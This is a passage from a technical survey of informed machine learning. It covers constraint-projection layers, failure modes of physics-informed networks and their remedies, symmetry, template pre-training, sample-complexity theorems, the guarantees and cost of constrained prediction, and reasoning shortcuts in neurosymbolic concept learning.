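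Some laws are simple enough to enforce exactly. Suppose a network predicts the mass of water in three connected tanks, which must sum to 10, and it outputs 3, 4 and 5. The total is 2 too high, so a final layer subtracts 2/3 from each output and returns 2.33, 3.33 and 4.33. For any set of linear equations Gy = g that don't repeat or contradict each other, *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) gives the correction as

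$$y' = y - G^\top (GG^\top)^{-1}(Gy-g)$$

In the example, G is the row (1, 1, 1) and g is 10, so Gy − g = 2 and GGᵀ = 3. The result is the nearest point that satisfies the law, so this is a form of repair that uses straight-line distance. The constraint is hard because the outputs sum to 10 for any weights and input.

If the true values obey the law, the correction cannot increase the total squared error. For true values of 2, 3 and 5, it lowers that error from 2 to 0.67. A single output can still get worse. Here the third moves from 5, the correct value, to 4.33.

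As with semantic conditioning, the developer can use the layer only at prediction time or during training as well. *Differentiable Projection for Constrained Deep Learning* (2021) describes both options.

Subtraction can produce negative values for quantities that can't be negative. If the total must be 10, outputs of 0, 4 and 8 would become −0.67, 3.33 and 7.33. *Hard-Constrained Deep Learning for Climate Downscaling* (2022), which uses such layers to conserve quantities like water mass when sharpening coarse climate maps, also describes a layer that rescales outputs. Multiplying 3, 4 and 5 by 10/12 gives 2.5, 3.33 and 4.17, and a zero stays at zero. Upper and lower bounds are usually harder to enforce. The layer in *Pinet* (2025) does so with a repeated calculation that includes clipping values to their bounds.

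The heat equation doesn't fit into a layer of this kind, because it restricts derivatives at infinitely many points instead of a short list of outputs. The developer can, however, build in the conditions at the start and the ends. If N is an ordinary network, the formula

$$\hat u(x,t) = \sin x + t\,x(\pi-x)\,N(x,t)$$

equals sin x at time zero and zero at both ends, whatever N outputs. Only the heat equation itself then remains as a penalty.

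### How physics-informed networks failed on simple equations

In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed that training with such a penalty can go badly wrong. They chose equations with known solutions so that they could measure the true error. They used a network with four layers of 50 units, tried a wide range of learning rates for each problem, and averaged the error over at least ten random starts.

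The simplest case was the convection equation,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + \beta\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = 0$$

which moves a wave along at speed β without changing its shape. The network coped with slow waves, but at β = 20 its relative error was already 75%. It also failed on a reaction equation, ∂u/∂t = ρu(1 − u), when the growth rate ρ was large, and on a reaction-diffusion equation, which adds the spreading term of the heat equation with a strength ν. They did not test spreading alone, because its solution soon flattens out and may be trivial to learn.

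Changing the weight of the penalty did not solve the problem. Krishnapriyan and colleagues proposed two remedies. In curriculum training, the network first learns an easy version of the equation, such as a slow wave, and training on a slightly harder version then starts from the network's learned weights. In time marching, the network learns the solution over a short stretch of time, and its prediction for the end of that stretch becomes the starting condition for the next.

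| Equation | Setting | Error, ordinary training | Error with remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% | Curriculum |
| Convection | β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% | Curriculum |
| Convection | β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% | Curriculum |
| Reaction-diffusion | ν = 2, ρ = 5 | 51% | 1.2% | Time marching |
| Reaction-diffusion | ν = 4, ρ = 5 | 88% | 1.6% | Time marching |
| Reaction-diffusion | ν = 6, ρ = 5 | 96% | 1.7% | Time marching |

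The curriculum succeeded with the same network, which shows that the network could represent the solution and that training had failed to find it. Krishnapriyan and colleagues attributed this failure to the penalty making the loss harder to minimise, and thought the training algorithm got stuck at a poor solution.

### Where the remedies stand in 2026

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) dispute that diagnosis in *FP64 is All You Need* and blame rounding instead. The usual training algorithm stops when the loss hardly changes, and 32-bit arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, can hide small but real improvements. They took a network that had failed on the convection equation, switched it to 64-bit arithmetic and continued training. The error fell steeply without the loss first having to rise, so the network had not been trapped. With 64-bit arithmetic from the start, plain networks solved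 all four of their test equations.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that this success depended on a dense grid of about 10,000 collocation points. On a wave equation with only 144 points inside the domain, a 64-bit network failed too. Their plots show that it failed because the residual was small at the collocation points but large between them. On the convection equation, the failed network started with the right wave and then output zero almost everywhere, which satisfies the equation but does not follow from the starting wave.

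Their remedy also penalises the slope of the residual, so that the residual can't be small at one point and large right beside it. Together with 64-bit arithmetic, this reduced the error on the convection equation at β = 50 to about 0.0005%, using 800 points in all. The 64-bit network of Xu, Liu and colleagues had an error of 0.7% with 10,403 points. Andersen and Matsubara's explanation is convincing for these cases, but they report a different problem on the Allen-Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp edges. There, the loss stayed as high at new points as at the training points, which indicates that training had stalled, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed the problem.

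He and Yuan compared two remedies in a preregistered experiment. One was 64-bit arithmetic. The other was a network that processes points in time order, with an "alignment" penalty when its predictions from overlapping stretches of time disagree. They counted a run as a success if its error was below 5%. The table gives their results for five random starts.

| Network | Convection, 32-bit | Convection, 64-bit | Reaction, 32-bit | Reaction, 64-bit |
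|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Time-ordered, no alignment | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Time-ordered, with alignment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The threshold understates how much 64-bit arithmetic helped. On convection, 64-bit arithmetic reduced the plain network's error from at least 80% in every run to 8% or less in four of the five. Even so, the results contradict the claim that precision is all a network needs. They also vary a lot with the random start. For one start of the aligned network, switching to 64-bit raised the error from 5% to 129%. He and Yuan did not test Andersen and Matsubara's penalty.

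The 2021 remedies help, but only within limits. In *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the convection equation with many wave speeds (β) and numbers of collocation points. Ordinary training broke down at about β = 25, while curriculum training worked up to about β = 50. A method that keeps adjusting the penalty during training reached a similar wave speed, but at β = 30 it needed 5,000 points, compared with 1,000 for curriculum training. The literature calls this method "hard-constrained" training, although it guarantees nothing between the points. With every method, some combinations of sparse points and fast waves still produced a low training loss and a wrong solution.

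Most of the remedies still fail on harder equations. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, modelled high-frequency sound in liquid metal and gave each network 136 values from a conventional simulation. Five established network designs typically failed, even with 64-bit arithmetic and a better training algorithm. A shallow network built from polynomials succeeded, with errors of around 1%. To model the higher vibrations of a beam, that network also needed both 64-bit arithmetic and the better algorithm.

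An ordinary network can now solve the equations that caused trouble in 2021, but no single remedy works reliably across equations. A low training loss is poor evidence of a correct solution. Calculating the residual at thousands of new points is a better check, and it doesn't require knowing the solution. Solving these test equations doesn't show that the networks are better than conventional solvers, which handle them easily.

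### Symmetries in the layers or in the data

A symmetry is a change to the input that has a predictable effect on the correct output. If a photograph of a cat rotates, the label stays the same, which is invariance. If the task is to outline the cat, the outline should rotate with the photograph, which is equivariance. For a change g and a function f, the two conditions are

$$f(gx) = f(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

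An equivariant layer satisfies the second condition because of how its weights are arranged. Consider an image with only two pixels, and let g be the mirror reflection that swaps them. A general linear layer with two outputs has four free weights, while an equivariant one has two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}$$

With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (3, 5) gives (11, 13), and its mirror image (5, 3) gives (13, 11). The outputs swap whenever the inputs do, for any values of a and b, so training can't break the symmetry.

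The alternative is data augmentation, in which the developer trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of each example. Here, the developer would train a layer with four free weights on both (3, 5) and (5, 3), each with its correct output. Training might end with the weights 2.1 and 1.0 in the first row and 0.9 and 2.0 in the second. The layer then turns (3, 5) into (11.3, 12.7) and (5, 3) into (13.5, 10.5), which are nearly mirror images. Augmentation is therefore approximate, because it encourages the symmetry on the training examples without guaranteeing it on new ones.

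The most familiar equivariant layer is the convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. If an object moves, the filter's response moves with it, apart from effects at the edges. Other layers extend this to quarter turns by applying each filter in four orientations. A 45-degree turn is harder because the rotated pixels don't line up with the grid. Software has to estimate their values, so the symmetry is only approximate.

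A developer can also make any trained classifier exactly invariant to quarter turns by averaging its outputs over the four orientations of the image. If the classifier gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 regardless of which orientation the photograph started in. This requires four passes through the network for each prediction.

Building an exact symmetry into a model does harm when the symmetry is wrong for the task. A digit classifier invariant to half turns can't tell a 6 from a 9, and a traffic-sign classifier invariant to reflection confuses "turn left" with "turn right". Augmentation is easier to limit, for example to rotations of up to 5 degrees. It also works for changes such as blur, for which there may be no suitable layer. Whether exact symmetry is still worth its restrictions in very large models is an empirical question.

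### Simulations and templates as training data

The simplest way to use a simulator is to add its results to the training data. For example, a developer can use a physics engine to generate thousands of stacks of blocks and label each one by whether it falls. The network can learn from these examples before it sees real data, which is called pre-training, or learn from both at the same time.

The survey by von Rueden and colleagues describes another method, in which the simulator's prediction becomes an input to the network. If a lake simulation predicts 14.0 °C at some depth and the measured temperature is 13.4 °C, the network only has to learn the correction of −0.6 °C. This method suits a simulator with regular errors. A network trained on the simulated values as correct labels would copy those errors. The method requires a simulation for every new prediction.

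Templates are an even more compact form of knowledge. In *Informed Pre-Training on Prior Knowledge*, von Rueden, Houben and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a network on the official symbols of 43 German traffic signs, with 100 slightly altered versions of each, and then trained it on photographs. As a control, they pre-trained another network on the same number of altered versions of real photographs. The table shows the average accuracy over ten runs.

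| Training photographs | No pre-training | Pre-trained on photographs | Pre-trained on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 16.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% |
| 592 | 65.0% | 64.2% | 76.0% |
| 4,710 | 59.0% | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| 37,890 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 95.5% |

The control makes it unlikely that extra training alone produced the gain. The templates raised accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points with the three smaller sets, but with all the photographs the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy was lower with 4,710 photographs than with 592 because the larger set consisted of sequences of 30 pictures of the same sign, and so contained fewer different scenes.

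With 592 photographs, the templates helped about as much as pre-training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Pre-training on ImageNet gave 76.3%, and using ImageNet first and then the templates gave 85.5%, so the two supplied different information. When von Rueden and colleagues transferred only some of the pre-trained layers, they found that ImageNet helped mainly through the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges, while the templates helped through the later ones, which represent whole signs.

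Mixing the templates into the training set also raised accuracy. Combining it with pre-training usually worked best, although with only 50 images of handwritten digits, pre-training alone was better. In either case, the network can depart from the templates if the photographs contradict them. That is useful when a template is out of date, but it means that templates, like augmentation, can't guarantee what the network will output.

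## Theorems on data savings and guaranteed outputs

The traffic-sign templates helped most when photographs were scarce. Theorems explain that knowledge can have this effect because it reduces the number of functions that must be told apart using labels. Proving that a model designed to follow a rule will always do so is easier than proving that knowledge saves data, but for many rules the calculation required for this guarantee is too slow to carry out.

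### Fewer candidates need fewer labels

Suppose a training algorithm starts with a finite list H of candidate functions, one of which is always right, and discards every candidate that disagrees with a training label. A candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε of all inputs agrees with n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e⁻ᵋⁿ. The probability that at least one such candidate survives is therefore below |H|e⁻ᵋⁿ. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

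$$n = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

labels. For a million candidates, an error limit of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, that is 369 labels. If a rule eliminates 99.9% of the candidates and leaves a thousand, 231 labels are enough. The rule removes almost every candidate but saves only 37% of the labels, because the number of labels depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

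The argument requires the right function to stay on the shortened list. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2024), in *Informed Machine Learning: Excess Risk and Generalization*, account for the possibility that it doesn't. They split the difference between a trained model's error and the lowest possible error into four parts:

$$E_{app} + E_{inf} + E_{est} + E_{opt}$$

E_app is the error of the best function in the original hypothesis set. E_inf is the extra error of the best function that the knowledge leaves in the set, so it is zero if the knowledge doesn't remove the original best one. E_est comes from having a limited number of examples, and E_opt from training that stops short of the best fit. Knowledge helps if it lowers E_est by more than it raises the other terms. It can raise E_opt by making the loss harder to minimise, as Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought had happened in their physics-informed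 networks. Most of the theorems below assume that training finds the minimum of the loss, so they don't rule out such failures. They also assume labels for the outputs themselves, whereas indirect labels such as digit sums can leave the concepts undetermined no matter how many labels there are.

### Penalties can bias a model

The formula above doesn't apply to neural networks, which have an infinite hypothesis set. Learning theorists instead measure how well the functions in the set can fit random labels, a quantity they call Rademacher complexity. A lower complexity gives a tighter limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution.

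*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure to compare a penalty with constrained prediction. In its setting, each input has one correct answer, and a rule specifies which answers are allowed. Let R(f) be the average probability that a model f gives to wrong answers, and V(f) the average probability that it gives to forbidden ones. Training with a penalty minimises R(f) + ρV(f), where ρ is the penalty's weight.

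The penalty shrinks the set of candidates. Suppose some model in the set never breaks the rule. Its total is at most 1, because its penalty is zero and R can't exceed 1. The trained model has the lowest total, so its ρV(f) is at most 1 and its V(f) is at most 1/ρ. With ρ = 10, training can only produce models that give forbidden answers an average probability of 0.1 or less. Estimating V requires no labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to rule out the other models.

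The saving may be small. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a linear classifier chooses among c answers and a rule excludes one of them. The limit on the complexity falls from √(c/m) to the average of √(c/m) and √((c − s)/m), where m is the number of examples and s depends on the inputs but can't exceed 1. For ten answers the reduction is at most 2.6%, which saves about 5% of the labels. The benefit is greater when few models come close to obeying the rule.

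The penalty can also make training choose a less accurate model, even if the rule is always true. For example, suppose the set contains only two models and ρ is 0.5:

| Model | Error R | Violation V | R + 0.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

Training chooses B, although A is more accurate. A forbidden answer is always wrong when the rule is true, so the ordinary loss already counts it as an error, and the penalty counts it again. Mistakes that obey the rule count only once. Wang and colleagues prove that

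$$R(f_0) \le R(f_\rho) \le R(f_0) + \rho\,\big(V(f_0) - V(f_\infty)\big)$$

where f₀ is the most accurate model in the set, f_ρ is the one that training with the penalty chooses, and f_∞ is the one that breaks the rule least. In the example, the upper limit is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.14. The bias disappears if the most accurate model is also the most compliant. A large network that can closely approximate the truth comes near to this, so the bias matters most for small models and heavy penalties.

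### Constrained prediction corrects violations

Constrained prediction keeps the trained model unchanged and lowers the score of every forbidden answer by an amount μ. When μ is infinite, this is semantic conditioning. If the rule is always true, conditioning reduces the average logarithmic loss by exactly the average semantic loss, as it did for the single street object. Conditioning therefore helps most when a model often breaks a true rule, whereas a penalty steers training away from such models.

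If the rule is false for a share V* of the inputs, Wang and colleagues show that the loss falls by at least

$$V(f)\,(1-e^{-\mu}) - \mu V^*$$

and that some positive μ helps if and only if V(f) is greater than V*. In other words, the model must break the rule more often than the truth does. Suppose the model gives forbidden answers an average probability of 0.20 and the rule is false for 5% of inputs. With μ = 1.4, the loss falls by at least 0.08. With an infinite μ it becomes infinite, because the model gives the correct answer a probability of zero on those 5%. A developer who doubts a rule should therefore lower the scores of forbidden answers without ruling them out.

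Constrained prediction, which lowers the scores of forbidden answers, leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so by this measure it doesn't narrow the generalisation gap. It makes a model trained on a given number of labels more accurate by correcting its violations. If the rule is sometimes false, constrained prediction can fail to improve a model already trained with a penalty for violations. For example, if the rule fails on 5% of inputs and some model in the set never breaks it, a penalty weight of 20 or more brings the trained model's violations down to 5% or less. Constrained prediction then can't reduce the loss any further.

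### Trading labels for approximate knowledge

Knowledge often takes the form of an approximate answer instead of a rule, such as an engineering formula that is roughly right for every input. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, analysed networks that learn from labelled examples and also from such a formula, applied to unlabelled inputs. The weight λ on the formula lies between 0 and 1. Ignoring a small term for incomplete training, their upper limit on the average loss on new data is

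$$(1-\lambda)\,Q_R + \lambda\,Q_K + C\sqrt{\frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{n_z}} + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{n_g}}}$$

where n_z is the number of labels, n_g is the number of unlabelled inputs away from the labelled ones, and C depends on the network. Q_K is the loss of a model that follows the formula as closely as possible. Q_R is the loss that remains when the network learns from imperfect labels with the formula's help.

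The formula has two roles. Near labelled inputs, the formula and the labels together determine the output, so the formula can smooth out label errors. Far from labelled inputs, the formula alone determines the output and substitutes for the missing labels. Yang and Ren therefore propose a separate weight for each role.

More weight on the formula reduces the need for labels but adds more of the formula's own error. If the target loss is τ, λQ_K must not exceed τ, so the largest useful weight is λ = τ/Q_K. The limit on the number of labels is then (1 − τ/Q_K)² times the limit without the formula. For a target of 0.1, this gives:

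| Loss of the formula (Q_K) | Labels needed, compared with no formula | Highest acceptable Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | Any |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 56% | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 0.11 |

Even a formula with four times the target loss saves almost half the labels if the labels are good. But the target holds only up to a constant factor, so these percentages show how the saving depends on the formula's quality and cannot be used to predict the result of a particular project.

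Yang and Ren conclude that no number of samples can reach the target if both the formula and the labels are too poor, for example with Q_K = 0.4 and Q_R = 0.2. But their theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it shows that the target is no longer guaranteed, not that it is impossible. The same caution applies to the percentages, because a smaller upper limit on the informed network's loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller.

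The theorem also requires enormous networks. Its proof covers the input space with small regions of radius φ, and the number of units in each layer must grow at least as fast as (1/φ)^(11b+4) for b inputs. With two inputs and a radius of 0.1, that factor alone is 10²⁶. Yang and Ren attribute the size to the proof method and say that much smaller networks are enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

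### A symmetry multiplies the sample

The results on symmetry are more precise. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, studied a method that predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. A function called the kernel, K, measures the similarity, and the prediction is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i K(x_i, x)$$

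where training chooses the weights aᵢ to fit the labels without making f too rough. To build in a symmetry, they use a kernel whose value stays the same when either input is transformed, so the prediction can't change either.

Let G be the set of transformations, including the one that changes nothing, and |G| the number of them. If this number is finite, the limit on the error above the noise is proportional to

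$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M)}{|G|\,n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

where vol(M) is the volume of the space of inputs, d is its dimension, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and s measures the smoothness of the function. The error depends on n only through the product |G|n, so each example is worth |G| examples.

For example, a repeating square pattern on a surface may look the same after any of eight transformations, made up of quarter turns and reflections. The position within the pattern has two dimensions, so if s = 2, the exponent is 2/3. With 1,000 measurements, the error is proportional to 1,000^(−2/3) = 0.01 without the symmetry and to 8,000^(−2/3) = 0.0025 with it. With the symmetry, 125 measurements give the same limit as 1,000 without it.

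The theorem assumes that the function is smooth and follows the symmetry exactly, that the inputs cover a bounded space without edges, and that the developer chooses the best penalty on roughness. Tahmasebi and Jegelka state it for evenly spread inputs but say it also holds for uneven ones. They also prove that no method can improve on this error by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This makes the result stronger than a comparison of two upper limits, both of which could be far from the true error.

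A set of five objects has 120 possible orders, so a model that ignores order gains a factor of 120. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, ignoring shifts gives a factor of 784 if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. A symmetry with infinitely many transformations, such as rotation by any angle, can also reduce the dimension d. For a cloud of m points in space, ignoring position and orientation lowers the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6.

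Multiplying the sample doesn't always reduce the error much. If the function has only two derivatives but the inputs have 100 dimensions, the exponent falls to 2/52, so eight times as many examples lower the limit on the error by only 8%. The symmetry still saves seven labels out of eight, but those labels would have lowered the limit only slightly.

The full factor also requires a large sample. For inputs on a sphere, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) that a symmetry always helps, but that the gain grows with the sample size and reaches |G| only in the limit.

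A function on a circle shows why. It is a sum of a constant and two waves at each frequency, so a model that uses frequencies up to k has 2k + 1 numbers to learn. If the function is symmetric under a reflection, only one of the two waves at each frequency remains, which leaves k + 1 numbers. The ratio of the two counts is 1.5 for k = 1 and 1.9 for k = 10, and it approaches 2, the number of transformations, as k grows. A small sample is only enough to learn the low frequencies, so it benefits less from the symmetry.

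These theorems compare regression with and without the symmetry on the same examples. They don't show that building the symmetry into the model is better than data augmentation. They apply to neural networks only indirectly, since very wide networks can behave like kernel methods under certain kinds of training.

### Equations can speed up learning

A differential equation can change how quickly the error falls as data accumulate. In *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) proved that minimising a loss that penalises both roughness and the residual of a linear differential equation is a form of kernel regression, with a kernel that depends on the equation. This let them use existing theorems about kernels to calculate how fast the model learns.

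They worked out one case completely. The equation is df/dx = 0, so the knowledge is that the function is constant. If f* is the true function and ‖df*/dx‖ measures how far it departs from the equation, the average squared error is at most of the order of

$$\left\|\frac{df^*}{dx}\right\| n^{-2/3} + n^{-1}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. If the equation is exactly right, only the term n⁻¹ remains, and reducing the error a hundredfold takes 100 times as many examples. Without the equation the usual rate is n^(−2/3), and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many. If the equation is only approximately right, the rate is again n^(−2/3), but the error is smaller the closer the equation is to the truth.

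Doumèche and colleagues tested this on noisy data from the constant function 1 and the function 1 + 0.1|x|, with the number of examples n ranging from 10 to 10,000. The error fell as n^(−1.02) for the constant function and as n^(−0.77) for the other, which is consistent with the theorem. The example is very simple, since learning a constant amounts to taking an average, but it shows that the gain comes from the equation leaving one unknown number to learn instead of a whole curve.

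*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) develops this idea and concludes that the dimension of the equation's solution set, not the number of adjustable parameters, determines how well a model generalises. For example, every solution of u″ = −u has the form a cos t + b sin t, so the data have to determine only two numbers, even if the model has thousands of weights. The analysis applies to nonlinear equations as well, but it centres on models that are linear in their weights. Extending it to neural networks remains future work.

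A wrong equation doesn't necessarily ruin the result. Doumèche and colleagues prove that if the weights of both penalties shrink at a suitable rate as the data grow, the data eventually outweigh the equation, and the model's error falls at least as fast as the usual rate for smooth functions, apart from logarithmic factors. The best weight depends on how wrong the equation is. The developer doesn't know this and has to estimate it, for example by testing several weights on data kept out of training.

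The kernel in this analysis is often hard to calculate. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed kernel learning*, approximate it with waves of different frequencies and report that the resulting method can be both faster and more accurate than a physics-informed neural network.

Earlier proofs mostly assumed that the true function was at least as smooth as the functions the kernel can produce, which real physical quantities often aren't. *PIKS* (Bona-Pellissier, Meanti and colleagues, 2026) proves without this assumption that, for linear equations and common kernels, the model approaches the true function and satisfies the equation in the limit of unlimited data. The general result doesn't specify how fast this happens, and the paper's error bounds for finite samples need stronger assumptions about the true function. In both methods the minimum of the loss has an explicit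 formula, so training can't get stuck before reaching it, as it can in a physics-informed neural network.

### Two guarantees for constrained prediction

*Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge* states the guarantees for semantic conditioning at prediction time as two propositions. These guarantees hold for any data distribution, number of examples and network size.

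First, the output always satisfies the rule, whatever the input and the weights, because the prediction step selects only from combinations the rule permits. At least one such combination exists unless the rule is self-contradictory.

The second, the no-harm proposition, is that conditioning never turns a right answer wrong, provided that the weights stay the same, the correct labels obey the rule, and the prediction step breaks ties in the same way. As before, this holds because a correct combination that is the most probable of all is also the most probable of the permitted ones.

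The proposition covers only answers in which every label is right. Suppose the street object is a car, while the network gives "car" 0.6 and "pedestrian" 0.7, as before. Without the rule, the network outputs both labels and gets "car" right. With the rule, it outputs only "pedestrian" and gets both labels wrong. Accuracy measured label by label could therefore fall even when the rule is true.

### The cost of exact calculation

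The proofs assume that a computer can find the most probable permitted combination. Penalties and conditioning during training also require the total probability of all permitted combinations. Calculating this total is at least as hard as counting the permitted combinations. If each of n independent labels has a probability of 0.5, every combination has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the total by 2ⁿ gives the number of permitted combinations. For the rule "not both car and pedestrian", the total is 0.75, so 0.75 × 4 = 3 combinations are permitted.

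Counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical rule is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every other problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the single best combination is also hard in general, because it requires determining whether any combination satisfies the rule.

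Many rules have a simpler structure. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) identifies which common types allow fast calculation, in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

| Type of rule | Total probability | Best permitted combination |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy in which each class has at most one parent | Fast | Fast |
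| Hierarchy in which a class can have several parents | Hard | Fast |
| Hierarchy with arbitrary pairs of exclusive classes | Hard | Hard |
| A fixed number of labels applies | Fast | Fast |
| Pairing in which nothing belongs to two pairs | Hard | Fast |
| Path through a network without loops | Fast | Fast |
| Path without repeated points through a network with loops | Hard | Hard |

If finding the best combination is the only computation that is fast, a developer can condition exactly at prediction but can't calculate an exact penalty or condition exactly during training.

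Rules about numbers of labels show how structure helps. Suppose exactly 10 of 20 labels must apply, which permits 184,756 combinations. Let P(i, j) be the probability that exactly j of the first i labels apply. Then

$$P(i,j) = p_i\,P(i-1,j-1) + (1-p_i)\,P(i-1,j)$$

because label i either applies or doesn't. Starting from P(0, 0) = 1, a computer reaches P(20, 10) after calculating about 200 numbers. It doesn't need to know which of the earlier labels apply, only how many.

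"Hard" describes how the computation grows in the worst case, so a small or favorable instance of a hard rule may still be manageable. Otherwise the developer can approximate the calculation or change the rule. An approximate search can still guarantee compliance if it considers only permitted combinations. However, it may miss the most probable one and so return a wrong answer where an exact search would have been right.

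Ledaguenel and colleagues describe how Ahmed and colleagues changed a rule that was hard to apply. The task is to find the route with the lowest total weight across a 12 by 12 map from a computer game, and the output must be a path without repeated points. Ahmed and colleagues permitted only paths of up to 29 steps, the longest in the training data. If the best route on a new map has 30 steps, their system can't output it, however good the network is.

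### Wrong rules and missed intentions

The limit of 29 steps breaks the assumption that correct labels obey the rule, and without that assumption conditioning can reduce the number of correct answers overall. Suppose the rule is that an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird, and 50 of 1,000 photographs show butterflies. Without the rule, the network labels 40 of the butterflies correctly and breaks the rule on 80 photographs of other animals. Conditioning makes those 40 butterfly labels wrong. If it corrects 30 of the other 80, the network ends up with 10 fewer correct answers, although every output now obeys the rule. More training data can't help with the butterflies, because the prediction step never outputs their correct labels.

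A rule can also be true but incomplete. Both guarantees then hold, but they may be of little use. For example, the rule "not both car and pedestrian" permits the output "neither" for a person standing in the road.

A guarantee covers the rule the developer wrote, which can differ from what the developer wanted. Suppose a driving system outputs two labels, "pedestrian ahead" and "stop", and the developer adds the rule that "pedestrian ahead" implies "stop". For a scene with a real pedestrian, the network gives "pedestrian ahead" a score of 0.6 and "stop" a score of 0.2.

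| Output | Probability | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, stop | 0.12 | Yes |
| Pedestrian, don't stop | 0.48 | No |
| No pedestrian, stop | 0.08 | Yes |
| No pedestrian, don't stop | 0.32 | Yes |

Without the rule, the network detects the pedestrian but fails to stop. With the rule, it outputs "no pedestrian, don't stop", the most probable combination the rule allows. The system complies with the rule by dropping a correct detection, and the car still doesn't stop. The no-harm proposition doesn't apply because the original answer was already wrong.

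The developer can prevent this by first deciding whether the network has detected a pedestrian and then deriving the action from that decision. The probability of 0.6 then counts as a detection, and the car stops. But if the network had given the pedestrian a probability of 0.4, the car would drive on and still comply with the rule. The rule only links one output of the network to another, so it doesn't guarantee what the developer wanted, which is that the car stops whenever there is a person in the road.

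## Theorems on what indirect labels leave undetermined

Whether a network learns to recognise pedestrians depends on its training labels. Informed models often learn only from final answers, such as whether a human driver stopped. The rules and these answers together may not determine what intermediate concepts such as "pedestrian" refer to.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Suppose a network takes dashcam images and predicts two concepts, "red light" and "pedestrian". The car must stop if either is present and go otherwise, and the training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". The table shows three ways, called readings, that the network could map the contents of a scene to the two concepts.

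| Scene | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Merged reading | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Red light | Stop |

All three readings give the right action in every scene, so they have the same training loss. Another million images with the same kind of label would only repeat these four rows. The swapped and merged readings are reasoning shortcuts because they produce correct answers and satisfy the rule but assign the wrong meaning to at least one concept.

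A shortcut does no harm if the developer needs only the action. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, stresses that shortcuts affect neither the accuracy of the answers nor their compliance with the rules. They do harm when somebody uses the concepts for another purpose. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. With either shortcut, the ambulance would treat a lone pedestrian as a red light and drive on.

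Under the merged reading, explanations and safety checks fail too. A car that stops for a pedestrian would report a red light as the reason. An engineer could also prove that the system stops whenever it outputs "pedestrian", but it never gives that output, so the proof would not show that the car stops for people in the road.

### Two small counts

In van Krieken and colleagues' experiment, the label for a pair of binary digits is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the network processes each image separately, with the same weights for both, it can read the digits correctly, swap 0 and 1, call every digit 0 or call every digit 1. The last two readings would give every pair the label 0, so the pairs labelled 1 rule them out. The correct and swapped readings both give the right label for every pair, so no further data of this kind can separate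 them.

Digit sums behave differently. Suppose the training data contain only 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, and let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the values that the network assigns to images of 0, 1 and 2. Then a₀ + a₁ = 1 and a₀ + a₂ = 2. Digits can't be negative, so a₀ is either 0 or 1:

| Image | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

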